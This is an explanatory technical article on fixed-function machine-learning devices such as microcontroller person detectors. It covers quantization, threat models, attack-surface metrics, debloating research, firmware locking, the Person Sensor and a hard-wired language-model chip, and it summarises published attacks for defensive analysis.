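# Fixed-function machine-learning devices: how removing functions reduces the attack surface, and what remains

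## A device that runs one model, and who might attack it

A fixed-function machine-learning device is an electronic device that does one job with one trained model. Its maker sets the code, the model and the settings before the device ships, and no interface on it lets anyone change them later. It could be a doorbell that reports whether someone is standing on the step, or a sensor that detects the sound of a worn motor bearing. Many products that do the same jobs also come with a phone app, a wireless link and a server that sends new software. Each extra function can add to the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put data into a device, take data out of it or take control of it.

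One example is a small camera module that reports whether a person is present. Person detection is the standard vision task for very small computers. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that use it to control heating and lighting, to spot poachers, or to wake a larger, higher-power computer only when somebody is there. The module comes in two versions. The connected one joins a Wi-Fi network and accepts settings and updates over it, while the fixed one has a lens, a chip and an output wire. Both run the same model, and a picture takes the same path through each.

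### The chip and its two memories

The module runs on a microcontroller, a small, cheap chip with a processor, memory and connections on one die. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022) lists a typical one as having 128 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage. A phone has 4 GB of working memory, about thirty thousand times as much, and 64 GB of storage. A common type of microcontroller costs 5 to 10 dollars and can run for months on a coin cell.

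Sizes vary a good deal around that figure. Machine learning on such chips is called TinyML. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on these devices, lists example boards with 340 KB to 1 MB of working memory, 1 to 2 MB of storage and processors that run at 120 to 216 MHz. Chips in STMicroelectronics' more recent *STM32N6 series* have more working memory, 4.2 MB, and a built-in circuit that performs up to 600 billion neural-network operations a second.

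The storage is usually flash memory, which the chip can erase and rewrite and which keeps its contents when the power is off. It holds the model and the firmware, the software that runs the device from power-on. Working memory, which is faster but loses its contents without power, holds the current picture and the half-finished results of the calculation. A thief who copies the camera module's flash therefore gets the model and the firmware, but no pictures unless the firmware was written to save them.

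A microcontroller also runs much less software than a phone or a laptop. Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*, contrasts it with a single-board computer, which has a general-purpose operating system and often a command line. A microcontroller may run a small operating system built for precise timing, or it may run bare-metal, with the firmware directly on the processor and no operating system.

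### One frame, from lens to output pin

The path starts at the image sensor, which turns light into numbers. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, built a typical arrangement on three commercial boards. A cheap sensor produces up to 30 frames a second. A dedicated circuit on the microcontroller, rather than the processor, copies each frame into the part of working memory that the neural network reads as input.

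The firmware then preprocesses the picture, converting it to the size and number format that the network takes as input. Person detection commonly uses pictures of 96 by 96 pixels. With one byte each for red, green and blue, a picture this size takes up 27,648 bytes, a fifth of the working memory of Saha and colleagues' typical chip. Every frame is the same size, so the firmware can reserve the space once and keep it.

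Then the chip performs inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The model here is a small neural network, a series of layers that each multiply their input values by stored numbers, called weights, and add up the products. Training fixes the weights, which determine what the model computes. *Pex* (2022), a paper on fitting networks into little memory, compares person detectors. One of the smallest needs 103 KB of storage, about 28 KB of working memory at its peak and 3.4 million multiplications per picture, and it gets 83.5% of test pictures right. A much larger one reaches 90.6% but needs 2.3 MB of storage, 929 KB of working memory and 194 million multiplications. Most of the boards in the 2024 survey could not run the larger model.

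Even the small networks fit only because engineers quantize them. Training normally works with 32-bit numbers that can take fractional values. Quantization replaces each of these with an 8-bit integer, which takes a quarter of the space and suits the simple arithmetic of a cheap processor. The 250 KB network in Espressif's *Person detection example*, a demonstration from a maker of Wi-Fi chips, would take roughly 1 MB in the original format, which is all the storage a typical microcontroller has. The usual method goes back to *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), and Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* builds on it with one formula:

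real value = (stored integer − zero point) × scale

The scale says how much one step of the integer is worth, and the zero point says which integer stands for zero. For weights the zero point is always 0. This choice saves work in the sums that make up a layer. Write *a* for the stored integers of the input, *w* for those of the weights and *z* for the zero point of the input. Leaving the scales aside, a layer has to compute

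Σ (a − z) × w = Σ a × w − z × Σ w

The last term doesn't depend on the picture, so a developer's tools can compute it before the device ships. The chip then computes only the first sum, whose terms are products of integers.

The last layer produces two scores, one for "person" and one for "no person", which add up to 1. Google's specification fixes the scale of such scores at 1/256 and their zero point at −128. If the chip outputs the integer 90 for "person", the score is (90 + 128) / 256, or about 0.85. The "no person" integer is then −90, which gives about 0.15. Darvishi warns against reading these model scores as probabilities that something is true. Somebody has to decide what to do with them.

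That decision is the threshold, the score at which the module reports a person. If the maker sets it at 0.6, the integer format turns this into a comparison with 26, because 25 stands for slightly less than 0.6. Darvishi treats thresholds as product settings, chosen according to the consequences of a missed person and a false alarm, and recommends further rules, such as requiring several frames in a row to agree. The threshold and these rules are ordinary code outside the network, but they affect the result as much as the network does. Anyone who could change the 26 to 127 could make the module almost never report a person, without changing any weights.

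Finally, the firmware sets the voltage on one pin of the chip high for "person" or low for "nobody", and the light switch or alarm wired to it responds. Going by the timings that Huckelberry and Garavagno's group report for person detection, the whole process takes about 0.16 seconds a frame on their slowest board and 0.04 seconds on their fastest, where the camera limited the speed.

The model's answer is often wrong even when no one is attacking it. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, an industry benchmark with a suite for tiny devices, sets a quality target of 80% accuracy for person detection. Banbury and colleagues got 85.7% from their best-trained small network, or one mistake in seven pictures, on a test set with equal numbers of empty and occupied scenes. Their models' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed people and false alarms, was 0.91 when a person filled most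 of the frame but 0.59 when the person took up less than a tenth of it. Part of that gap arose because they left very distant people out of the training pictures. The models also had trouble with paintings and photographs of people, scoring 0.71. An intruder who stays at the far end of the garden can therefore exploit a weakness of the model without any technical skill.

### Three attackers

The most useful way to sort attackers is by what they can reach. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard for rating security flaws on a scale up to 10, similarly sorts flaws by the access an attacker needs. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* reproduces its definitions, which separate flaws by whether an attacker can exploit them from anywhere on a network, only from the same local network, or only with access to the machine itself.

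The first attacker attacks over the internet. They can affect the camera module only if software on it exchanges messages with the outside, such as a settings page, a link to the maker's cloud service, or a program that fetches updates. This attacker is worrying because a method that works on one unit works on every unit with the same firmware, and the attacker can try it without travelling.

The second attacker is nearby and can reach the device by radio or through the camera lens. A person in a parked car can listen to Wi-Fi or Bluetooth traffic, or impersonate the router that the module connects to. Anyone who can walk into view of the camera, or put up a poster there, can supply the module with input, and a person detector has to accept input from strangers to be useful. CVSS has no natural place for attacks through the lens. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues file deliberately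 misleading inputs under physical access, although a passer-by need never touch the device.

The same survey gives a rough idea of how much the risk depends on the radio. It scores eleven kinds of attack for severity, and the three highest all work through a communication link: eavesdropping (6.5), secretly altering messages between two parties (7.5) and tampering with model updates (7.5). Attacks it classes as physical score between 4.2 and 6.1. The scores are judgements about an idealised device with a network connection and an update mechanism, not counts of incidents, so we can learn little from them about how often anyone attempts these attacks.

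The third attacker has the device in hand, after unscrewing it from a wall or buying one in a shop. An easy attack is to connect a cable to the port that the developers used for debugging and read out the flash. Harder methods include recording the chip's power consumption to work out what it is calculating, and fault injection, which disturbs the chip physically, for example through its power supply, so that it computes or stores a wrong value. Researchers differ on which of these attacks they consider. The attacker in *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) can copy an unprotected model out of flash, but the paper's threat model, its statement of which attackers the design should stop, excludes power measurements and fault injection. A claim that a device resists "physical attack" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which attacks it covers.

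### What they are after

An attacker who can run their own code on the device gains the most when it has a network connection. A hijacked connected camera can send its pictures elsewhere, flood other machines with traffic or serve as a way into the rest of the home network. Hijacking a single unconnected module gives an attacker little beyond control of the voltage on its pin.

An attacker may only want the device to give a wrong answer. A burglar would like the module to report an empty garden, and a vandal might prefer repeated false alarms. The attacker can change the device by replacing the model or moving the threshold, or leave the device alone and change the scene with an adversarial input. This is an input altered on purpose so that the model answers wrongly although the device processes it exactly as designed. The 2026 experiments by Huckelberry and Garavagno's group aimed to cause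 wrong answers with adversarial inputs, and the group suggests that an attacker could print a pattern on clothing that defeats person detection. They did not test printed clothing. They fed digital images straight into the hardware, which is easier than fooling a camera with a patterned shirt.

The third thing an attacker may want is private data. Saha and colleagues count privacy among the main reasons for running a model on the device, since the pictures then need never leave it. But the model's outputs can still reveal private information. If a module sends a Wi-Fi message only when it detects somebody, a neighbour can learn from the timing of the messages when the house is occupied, even without being able to read them. According to the 2024 survey, weights can also carry traces of sensitive material from the training data.

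The last thing worth taking is the model. Banbury and colleagues estimate that checking the labels of their six million pictures by hand would cost about 600,000 dollars, and a competitor who copies a finished model avoids such costs. A copy can also help an attacker make the original give wrong answers, as the 2026 experiments show. The researchers used a second microcontroller to imitate the camera, sent 50,000 pictures through the board and watched the output pin. For person detection, this takes between half an hour and a little over two hours, depending on the board. They then trained an imitation of the model on the answers and used it to work out which small changes to a picture would mislead the original. They did not have to open the chip or read its flash. Someone who has one module on a workbench for an evening can prepare an attack on other units of the same product, then carry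 it out as a passer-by.

Which of these attackers can a maker stop by leaving functions out of the module? Which can still succeed against a module that only takes in pictures and sets the voltage on one pin?

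## What an attack surface is, and how to tell whether it has shrunk

To find out what a maker gains by leaving a function out, someone has to compare the module's attack surface before and after, which requires an exact definition of the term. NIST's *attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as the points on a system's boundary that an attacker can try to use. A point counts even if the code behind it has no flaw. The attack surface also depends on where someone draws the boundary, and a camera module in its casing has a different boundary from the house whose lights it switches.

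Theisen, Munaiah and Williams, in *Attack Surface Definitions*, found that 71% of the papers they reviewed neither defined "attack surface" nor cited a definition. A "smaller attack surface" can therefore mean fewer open network ports, fewer lines of code or fewer known bugs, and one of these can fall without the others.

### From small designs to counted entries

The advice to keep systems small is older than the term "attack surface". In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles and put "economy of mechanism" first, meaning that the design should be as simple and small as possible. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list to five principles that Saltzer drew in 1974 from Multics, an early multi-user system. Small size matters because an error that opens an unwanted way in does not show up in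 normal use, when users do not try improper routes. People have to find it by reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which they can do only if the system is small. Levchenko was still teaching from the original page in 2017, in the lecture slides *Principles*.

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, shifted attention from how much code a system has to how much of it an attacker can reach. They counted "attack opportunities" instead of bugs and used the count to compare versions of Windows. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues turned this into a general procedure in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007), and Manadhata and Wing published a journal version, *An Attack Surface Metric*, in 2011.

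The procedure starts with an inventory of what an attacker could use. Entry points are functions that receive data from outside, either directly or through another function. Exit points are functions that send data out. Channels are connections, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are stored data that both the attacker and the system can reach, such as a settings file that an attacker alters and the system later reads. In the camera module, the code that collects a frame is an entry point. The preprocessing and the neural network are indirect entry points, because the frame passes through them, and the code that sets the output pin is an exit point. The connected version adds a good deal of network code, along with two kinds of untrusted data, stored settings and a downloaded model.

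Each item then gets a weight:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

For a function, damage potential depends on the rights it runs with, since an attacker who takes it over acquires those rights. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for stored data on the type. Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker must first obtain. The attack surface is the set of three totals, one each for functions, channels and data:

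⟨ Σ functions, Σ channels, Σ data ⟩

Manadhata and colleagues tried this on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. They assigned 5 to the highest rights on the machine, 1 to the effort of reaching something without logging in and 3 to the effort of reaching it as a logged-in user. A function with the highest rights therefore contributes 5 if it can be reached without logging in and about 1.7 if it requires a login. Courier's totals were 522 for functions, 2.25 for channels and 72.1 for data, and Cyrus's were 383.6, 3.25 and 66.5. (The counts and weights printed for Courier's functions add up to about 474, which leaves the order unchanged.) Cyrus has the smaller surface in functions and data, and Courier in channels. The procedure doesn't rank the servers overall, so an administrator has to decide which total matters most.

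The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change the result. In a comparison of two file-transfer servers with almost the same number of entry and exit points, 107 and 109, one set of weights gave totals of 350 for ProFTPD and 445 for Wu-FTPD. Another set, with a much wider gap between high and low rights, gave 1,785 and 1,672, reversing the order. In the comparison of mail servers, Cyrus had a larger channel total than Courier whatever the weights, because it opened every type of channel that Courier did and one more. Two systems can be compared without agreeing on weights if everything an attacker can reach on one is also on the other and at least as easy to reach there.

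Manadhata and colleagues point out that the measure does not reflect code quality and leaves out side channels, which are leaks through, for example, power consumption. Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* summarises the formal model behind the measure. In that model, a larger attack surface gives the same attacker more potential attacks. How many of those attacks work depends on the system's flaws.

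The measure is also coarse for a device as small as the camera module. If all the firmware runs with full rights, every function has the same damage potential and only effort varies. A function that reads Wi-Fi packets before any login would score 5, and so would the function that collects frames, because anyone can stand in front of a camera without permission. But packets vary in length and format, which gives a programmer more chances to mishandle them than frames, which are all the same size.

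### The two versions of the module

For two versions of one product, a plain list is more useful than weighted totals.

| Way in or out | Who can reach it | What it can give an attacker | Connected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi radio | Anyone within range, and anyone on the internet whose traffic gets through the router | Traffic to record; control of the chip if the network code has a flaw | Yes | No |
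| Administration page | Anyone on the home network, or further away if the router exposes it | The threshold and other settings | Yes | No |
| Cloud account | Anyone with the owner's password, or an intruder on the maker's server | A record of when people are at home; remote control of settings | Yes | No |
| Model downloader | Anyone who controls or can impersonate the maker's server | A different model, possibly on every unit sold | Yes | No |
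| USB port | Someone holding the module, or malicious software on a computer it is plugged into | Replacement firmware, or a copy of the existing one | Yes | No |
| Debug port | Someone who has opened the casing | The contents of the flash and full control | Open | Locked |
| Lens | Anyone who can walk into view or put up a poster | Wrong answers | Yes | Yes |
| Output pin | Anyone who can touch the wire or see the light it switches | Whether someone is there; answers from which to imitate the model | Yes | Yes |
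| Power supply | Anyone who can reach the lead | A dead module; power measurements; a chance to inject faults | Yes | Yes |

The fixed module keeps four of the nine rows, and they are no easier to access than on the connected module. Its surface is therefore smaller however the rows are weighted, provided that the lock on the debug port does not open a new way in. Other equipment can read the output pin, but the firmware takes no input from that pin.

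Some rows depend on others. The administration page, the cloud account and the model downloader all reach the module through Wi-Fi, so leaving out the radio removes four rows at once. Removing only the page removes one row and leaves the others open to an attacker on the network. Without the radio, the only attackers left are people who can stand in front of the lens, see or touch the wiring, or open the case.

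### Trusted code, limited rights and isolation

Three other ideas in computer security are easy to confuse with a small attack surface, and a change that improves one can worsen another.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Suppose the maker of the connected module puts a login in front of the administration page. The functions behind it now take more effort to reach, so the measured surface shrinks. But the safety of the settings depends on the code that checks and stores passwords, so the trusted computing base grows.

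Under least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, every program should run with the fewest rights its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents or errors. A maker who removes the operating system removes its services from the attack surface, but may also lose the mechanism that stopped the image-handling code from rewriting the flash memory. In that case, an attacker has fewer ways in but can do more with each one.

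Isolation limits how far damage spreads. In its extreme form, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, no information or control passes between compartments. Parts that work together cannot be separated so thoroughly. If the maker moves the Wi-Fi code to a second chip, a flaw in that code no longer exposes the pictures directly, but the main chip must now accept messages from the second one. This new channel enlarges the attack surface even though isolation has improved.

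### Why a missing function differs from a guarded one

Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason why security is so hard to demonstrate. The requirement is negative, to prevent every unauthorised action, and in 1975 nobody had a complete method for building large systems that met it. Leaving a function out gets round the difficulty for part of the problem. The reasoning concerns an attack class, a group of attacks that need the same feature of the device in order to work:

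1. Every attack in the class needs a particular feature that the attacker can reach.
2. The device does not have that feature.
3. Therefore no attack in the class can succeed against the device.

Attacks that send the module a forged model over the network need code that receives a model and stores it. The fixed module has no such code and no network connection, so it makes sense to call these attacks impossible, however skilled the attacker is. A password on the downloader would be weaker protection, because an attacker might steal it, guess it or find a mistake in the check. In Manadhata and colleagues' formula, a password increases the effort, whereas removing the downloader deletes its item from the sum.

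The argument is valid, so any weakness must be in the premises. It is easy to get the first premise wrong by confusing a class of attacks with an attacker's goal. A burglar who wants the module to report an empty garden could send it a forged model, but could also hold something misleading in front of the lens. Removing the downloader prevents only the first attack. A maker can also overlook a feature that serves the same purpose as the one removed. Changing the threshold seems to need the administration page, but a flaw in the Wi-Fi code might let an attacker overwrite the number in memory. Removing the page but keeping the radio makes remote changes to the threshold harder but not impossible.

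The second premise is about what is physically in the device, which may differ from what the manual lists. Dead code, which is present but never runs, is an awkward case. Suppose the maker's tools copied a small web server into the firmware along with some other library, and no part of the program calls it. An attacker cannot send it a request, and so cannot reach a bug in how it reads requests. Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, judged that flaws in library functions a program cannot reach are exploitable only in extreme or contrived circumstances.

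Dead code can still help an attacker who has got in some other way. In a code-reuse attack, the attacker uses a flaw elsewhere to control the order in which the processor runs its instructions, then strings together short pieces of the existing program, called gadgets, to do something its programmers never intended. This works even if the device refuses to run code the attacker supplies. The unused web server is not a way in, but its gadgets can make another way in more useful to the attacker. To attack the fixed module like this, the attacker would first need a flaw in the code behind one of the four remaining rows.

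A feature that is only switched off is a worse case, because it may come back. If the administration page is still in the firmware and a stored setting disables it, anyone who can change the setting can restore the page, so the second premise is false. The setting is only a guard, and its strength depends on who can change it. The same is true of the fixed module's locked debug port. Because the port still exists, the argument from absence does not cover it.

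Switching functions off can still be worthwhile. *RVDebloater* (2026) describes a system that blocks functions in a robotic vehicle's firmware when the current mode of operation does not need them. In tests on six vehicles, it cut the attack surface by an average of 41% when the needed functions were identified by analysing the code, and by 85% when they were identified by recording which functions ran. The system stopped three attacks, with a 3.9% slowdown. However, the blocked functions remain in the firmware, and some become available again when the mode changes, so an attacker who could force a change might get them back.

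In the third case both premises are true of the module, but the function has moved elsewhere. Suppose the fixed module's wire runs to a home computer that records the detections, sends alerts and has a cloud account. The module is as closed as before, but most of the rows in the connected version's table now apply to the computer. An intruder on the computer can ignore the module's output or fake it. The house is therefore less well protected than the module's table suggests, so the comparison should be between whole installations. The intruder still cannot use the wire to fetch pictures or replace the model, because it carries only a high or low voltage.

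### What happens when people cut code out

The best measurements of the effect of removing code come from research on debloating, which means stripping unneeded code from existing programs. Most of these programs run on servers and desktop computers, so the measurements are indirect evidence about a camera module whose maker never included the unneeded features.

Removing unused code from web applications can eliminate many known vulnerabilities. In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis located 69 known vulnerabilities in the source code of four popular web applications, including WordPress. They exercised the applications with scripted tutorials, random clicking, a crawler and a vulnerability scanner, recorded which code ran, and deleted the rest. Deleting whole files shrank the applications by 33% on average, and deleting individual functions shrank them by 47%. The deletions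 removed up to 60% of the known vulnerabilities. In *Minimalist*, Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues analysed the code instead of recording which parts ran. They removed 18% of the code on average, which eliminated 38% of known vulnerabilities.

Brown and colleagues distrust such counts. A known flaw usually has a patch, and installing it is safer than cutting code out. Cutting code removes an unknown flaw only if the flaw happens to be in code that the user doesn't need. So the share of flaws removed depends mainly on what the user needs and where the flaws are, and is a poor measure of the tool. This objection is weaker for a fixed-function device than for a web application. A device with one function needs very little code, so a larger share of any unknown flaws should be in code that its maker can leave out.

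In tests of ten debloating tools on 20 programs, only 13% of attempts produced a program that still worked properly and held up under unexpected inputs. Removing library functions that the program never calls succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts, but only six attempts to remove features succeeded. Most measures of how useful the remaining code would be to an attacker barely changed.

That last result has a precedent. Many researchers had taken a falling number of gadgets as proof of better security, until Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, checked what the remaining gadgets could do. They examined 21 slimmed-down versions of 13 programs, and all 21 had fewer gadgets than the originals. In four of them, however, the gadgets covered more of the kinds of operation that an attacker needs. The most heavily trimmed version of libcurl, a library for transferring data, lost 40% of its gadgets,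 yet the rest covered 10 of the 11 kinds needed for a practical attack, up from 9. (On a stricter list of 35 kinds, its coverage fell by one.)

This happens because a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, arranges the instructions differently when some of the source is removed. When Brown and Pande deleted eight lines from one libcurl function, three separate blocks of instructions merged into one and the compiler reordered the result, which removed one gadget and introduced two new ones. Across the 21 versions, at least a third of the remaining gadgets were new.

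Careless removal can also create more ordinary flaws. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) trimmed 11 programs by hand, with two people working independently, and judged eight automatic tools against the results. Tools that keep only the code that runs during tests deleted up to 94% of the lines that should have stayed. Much of this deleted code handled errors, which tests rarely trigger. One trimmed version of uniq, a program that filters out repeated lines, looped endlessly when given one file name too many, because the check that should have stopped it was gone. Tools that analyse the code without running it made few such mistakes, but on average kept 77% of the functions they should have removed.

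A half-removed feature can be more dangerous than an intact one. One tool trimmed the compression program gzip so that it would only decompress, but left some of the compression code in place. A user who asked the trimmed program to compress a file lost the file and got no output. The maker of the camera module can avoid this by building the firmware without the web server or downloader from the start, so that no leftover code remains for a stray input to reach. The checks on what the module still accepts have to stay, including those for a camera that stops sending frames, even if they never run in testing.

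## How fixed is fixed: from locked firmware to weights built into the chip

A maker can leave the web server and the downloader out of the camera module's firmware, but that firmware is still stored in rewritable flash. To judge how fixed a device is, a buyer has to know what can change after it leaves the factory and who can change it.

A device's code, weights, settings and stored state may each be fixed or changeable. The code is the instructions that the processor carries out. Settings, such as the threshold, adjust the device without replacing its code or weights. Stored state is whatever the device records while it runs, such as the number of consecutive frames that contained a person, or a list of faces it has learned to recognise.

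An attacker may not care which of the four they change. A burglar who wants the module to report an empty garden could install firmware that never raises the output pin, load weights that miss people in dark coats, or raise the detection threshold. If the module ignores members of the household, the burglar could add their own face to its list. Building the weights into the chip therefore does little to stop a burglar who can write to the ordinary flash where the threshold is stored.

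The maker cannot fix all of the module's state, because the module has to write every frame into working memory, but can decide whether any state survives a power cut. If none does, and nobody can rewrite the flash, unplugging the module returns it to its factory condition and removes an attacker who had taken over the running program.

### From rewritable flash to wired-in weights

Makers have five main ways to store code and weights, listed here from the easiest to change to the hardest.

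| Storage | What a change requires | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritable flash | A programming cable, an update function, or a flaw that lets an attacker run code | Anyone who gets that far |
| Flash with signed boot | Firmware signed with the maker's private key | The maker, or someone who has stolen the key |
| Flash with programming disabled | Defeating the chip's lock | Nobody, if the lock holds |
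| Mask ROM | A new chip | The maker, for units not yet built |
| Weights in the arithmetic circuits | A new chip | The maker, for units not yet built |

With signed boot, the chip starts by running a small program that nobody can rewrite. This program computes a short fingerprint of the firmware in flash and uses the maker's public key to check it against a digital signature. Only the holder of the matching private key can produce a valid signature, so the chip won't run firmware from anyone else.

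The signature check covers only what the maker signed. If the signature covers the code but the model sits in a separate part of the flash, an attacker can replace the weights and the module will still start normally. An old version with a valid signature and a known flaw also passes, unless the chip keeps a record of the oldest version it may run. The maker can still change everything, so the owner is trusting the maker's future decisions as well as its past ones.

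Disabling programming removes the maker's access too. Many microcontrollers have lock settings that close the debug port and block writing to the flash. On some chips, a person with a cable can remove the lock by first erasing the whole flash, which keeps the old firmware secret but lets that person install their own. Other chips offer a permanent lock. Locking the debug port may still leave the running firmware able to rewrite its own flash. In that case, a flaw in the code that handles frames could let an attacker make a lasting change without using the port.

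Mask ROM is memory whose contents the factory sets in the chip's wiring. It has no write operation, so an attack that needs to rewrite the weights cannot work. However, a processor still has to fetch each weight from the ROM before using it. An attacker who controls the processor could make it fetch different numbers from working memory instead, at least until the chip loses power.

Building the weights into the arithmetic circuits removes that step. To multiply a number by a weight of 5, a circuit can add the number to a copy shifted two binary places, because 5x = 4x + x. The wiring fixes the weight at 5, and no part of the circuit accepts another value. An attacker who controls the rest of the chip could still feed this circuit false input or ignore its output, but could not make it run a different model.

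Fixing the weights can also save hardware. In *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, Kamal and Pedram (2026) designed small image generators for circuits that work only at extremely low temperatures. They estimate that a version with reloadable weights would need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as one with wired-in weights. These figures come from design software, and the ratio would not hold for an ordinary microcontroller, because memory takes an unusually large amount of circuitry in the low-temperature technology. But a product with wired-in weights needs its own chip, which pays off only if the maker sells a great many of them.

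### The three-pin sensor

*Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) proposes the published design closest to the fixed camera module. Its example is a person detector with a lens and three pins, two for power and one that goes high when somebody is there. The paper criticizes the usual design, in which the model shares one chip and one memory with the rest of the product's software. Any of that software may be able to read the camera's pictures. An auditor who wants to be sure that the product cannot spy on people therefore has to check all of it, including network code from other companies, and the next software update can invalidate the audit.

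They propose putting the camera, the processor and the model in a separate component that outputs only conclusions. They would leave out networking, which they say "dramatically increases the attack surface", and the ability to update the software. Most suitable processors support updates, and the group concedes that giving them up may seem perverse. They accept the loss because users cannot rely on a promise about privacy if the maker can change the device's behaviour after the sale. As a result, the maker cannot correct the model when real-world conditions drift away from its training data.

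The proposal is less strict about weights. A farm might want to detect rodents instead of people, and Warden and colleagues suggest retraining the last few layers of a standard model and uploading the result to the sensor. They call the risk manageable because only the model's parameters would change, not the executable code. This is weak reassurance for a detector, because someone who can upload weights can supply a model that works normally except when a man in a particular hat is in view, without changing any code. They add that it might be better to load custom models during manufacturing, which would keep the finished sensor's weights fixed.

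They also recommend a microcontroller with no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or cellular radio, so that an auditor can confirm from the parts alone that the sensor can't join a network. This is much easier than verifying that the firmware never switches a radio on.

### What the Person Sensor let its host change

Warden also worked at Useful Sensors, which began selling a product built on these ideas, the Person Sensor, in 2022 and has since retired it. The sensor was a small board with a camera and a microcontroller. It looked for faces instead of whole bodies and reported them to a host computer or microcontroller over two data wires, with two more wires for power. Useful Sensors' *Person Sensor Developer Guide* says the company offered no way to load firmware, replace the model or read the pictures, because offering one could allow "unchecked changes to the sensor's behavior".

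Each report was 39 bytes long. Apart from some bookkeeping, it held the number of faces and eight values for each of up to four faces:

- the sensor's confidence that it had found a face
- four numbers for the position of a box around the face
- whether the face was pointing at the camera
- an identity number, and the sensor's confidence in it

The identity number came from an optional second model, which recognised up to eight people. To protect privacy, the sensor output an arbitrary number from 0 to 7 in place of any measurement of the face. Useful Sensors warned developers not to rely on this number as the only security check.

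The host had no command for requesting a picture, but the connection could carry one. At its top speed of 400,000 bits a second, a full camera frame of 640 by 480 pixels would have taken about six seconds. Even a single output pin could transmit a picture, as a long series of high and low voltages, if someone wrote firmware to do it. A narrow connection limits what the host can request from a device that works as described, but it does not show that the device works that way, so Warden and colleagues also want outside auditors to be able to inspect the firmware.

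The host could also write to the sensor. Seven settings were open to it:

| Setting | Default | What a hostile host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Continuous | Put the sensor on standby, so that it sees nobody |
| Face recognition | Off | Switch recognition on or off |
| Single capture | Not triggered | Take one reading while the sensor is on standby |
| Label the next face | Not triggered | Register a stranger under the owner's number |
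| Keep faces without power | On | Make a false registration survive a power cut |
| Erase faces | Not triggered | Make the sensor forget the owner |
| Indicator light | On | Turn off the green light that shows the sensor has seen someone |

None of these settings replaces the model, but an attacker could use several of them to get the results they would want from a replacement. A burglar who controls the host could put the sensor on standby, but this adds little because they could already ignore its reports. Changes to the stored faces are worse because they can outlast the intrusion. After the owner cleans up the host, the sensor may still have a stranger's face stored under the owner's number.

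The company's documents are unclear about how long the faces stayed there by default. According to the guide's explanation of identity numbers, the sensor loses them when the power goes off unless the host instructs it to keep them, but the guide's list of settings gives permanent storage as the default. *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart, Warden and colleagues, 2023) includes a full datasheet for the product. The datasheet's list of settings also has permanent storage switched on, yet its privacy label states that the device stores no data. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets depend on the honesty and accuracy of whoever supplies the information.

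The code and weights are harder to classify among the five kinds of storage. Useful Sensors wrote that it did not "support" new firmware, and the datasheet's label adds that nobody can change it. Neither document explains how the company prevented changes. If it used a permanent lock, the product would belong with flash that has programming disabled, but if it only kept the programming method secret, the product would be no more secure than rewritable flash. Kudelski Security, an outside firm, audited version 1.0, but the datasheet does not include the firm's findings.

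The hardware also had more in it than the interface exposed. The parts list for version 1.0 includes a microphone, although the detailed privacy label mentions only visual data. Around December 2023 the company moved to version 2.0, which used an ESP32-S3, an Espressif processor with built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The previous year's proposal had recommended a chip with no radio to help auditors. The two-wire I2C connection worked exactly as before, so a customer would have noticed no difference. But an auditor could no longer rule out networking from the parts list and would have had to examine the firmware.

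Stewart and colleagues also built a person detector and published the design. It uses about $15 worth of parts, takes a picture every second, and sends the host a single byte giving its confidence that someone is there. They write that "no security mechanisms are implemented" because the device has so few resources. Its firmware sits in a separate 36-cent flash chip, and anyone with the board and a cable can replace the firmware using the same tools the researchers used to install it. The sensor therefore exposes less to its host than the Person Sensor did, because it doesn't register faces, but more to someone with physical access.

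Limited resources only partly explain why the firmware was left unprotected. Checking a signature at power-on takes memory and time, but permanently locking the flash uses no processing power, though the chip must support it. A lock would also have stopped other researchers from modifying the board, and the design was published partly so that they could.

### A language model in the wiring

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, has taken fixed weights much further. In February 2026 it introduced HC1, a chip that runs Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's already published language model with about 8 billion weights. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, describes the chip as hard-wired in *The path to ubiquitous AI* and gives speed as the reason. Ordinary AI chips spend much of their time and power moving weights from memory to the circuits that multiply by them. HC1 avoids this transfer by holding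 the weights in mask ROM on the same chip as the arithmetic.

Bajic reports that the chip generates 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest rival in the company's comparison, with a tenth of the power. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas compressed the weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a graphics processor. Even at 3 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 3 GB, about 12,000 times as much as Espressif's person detector.

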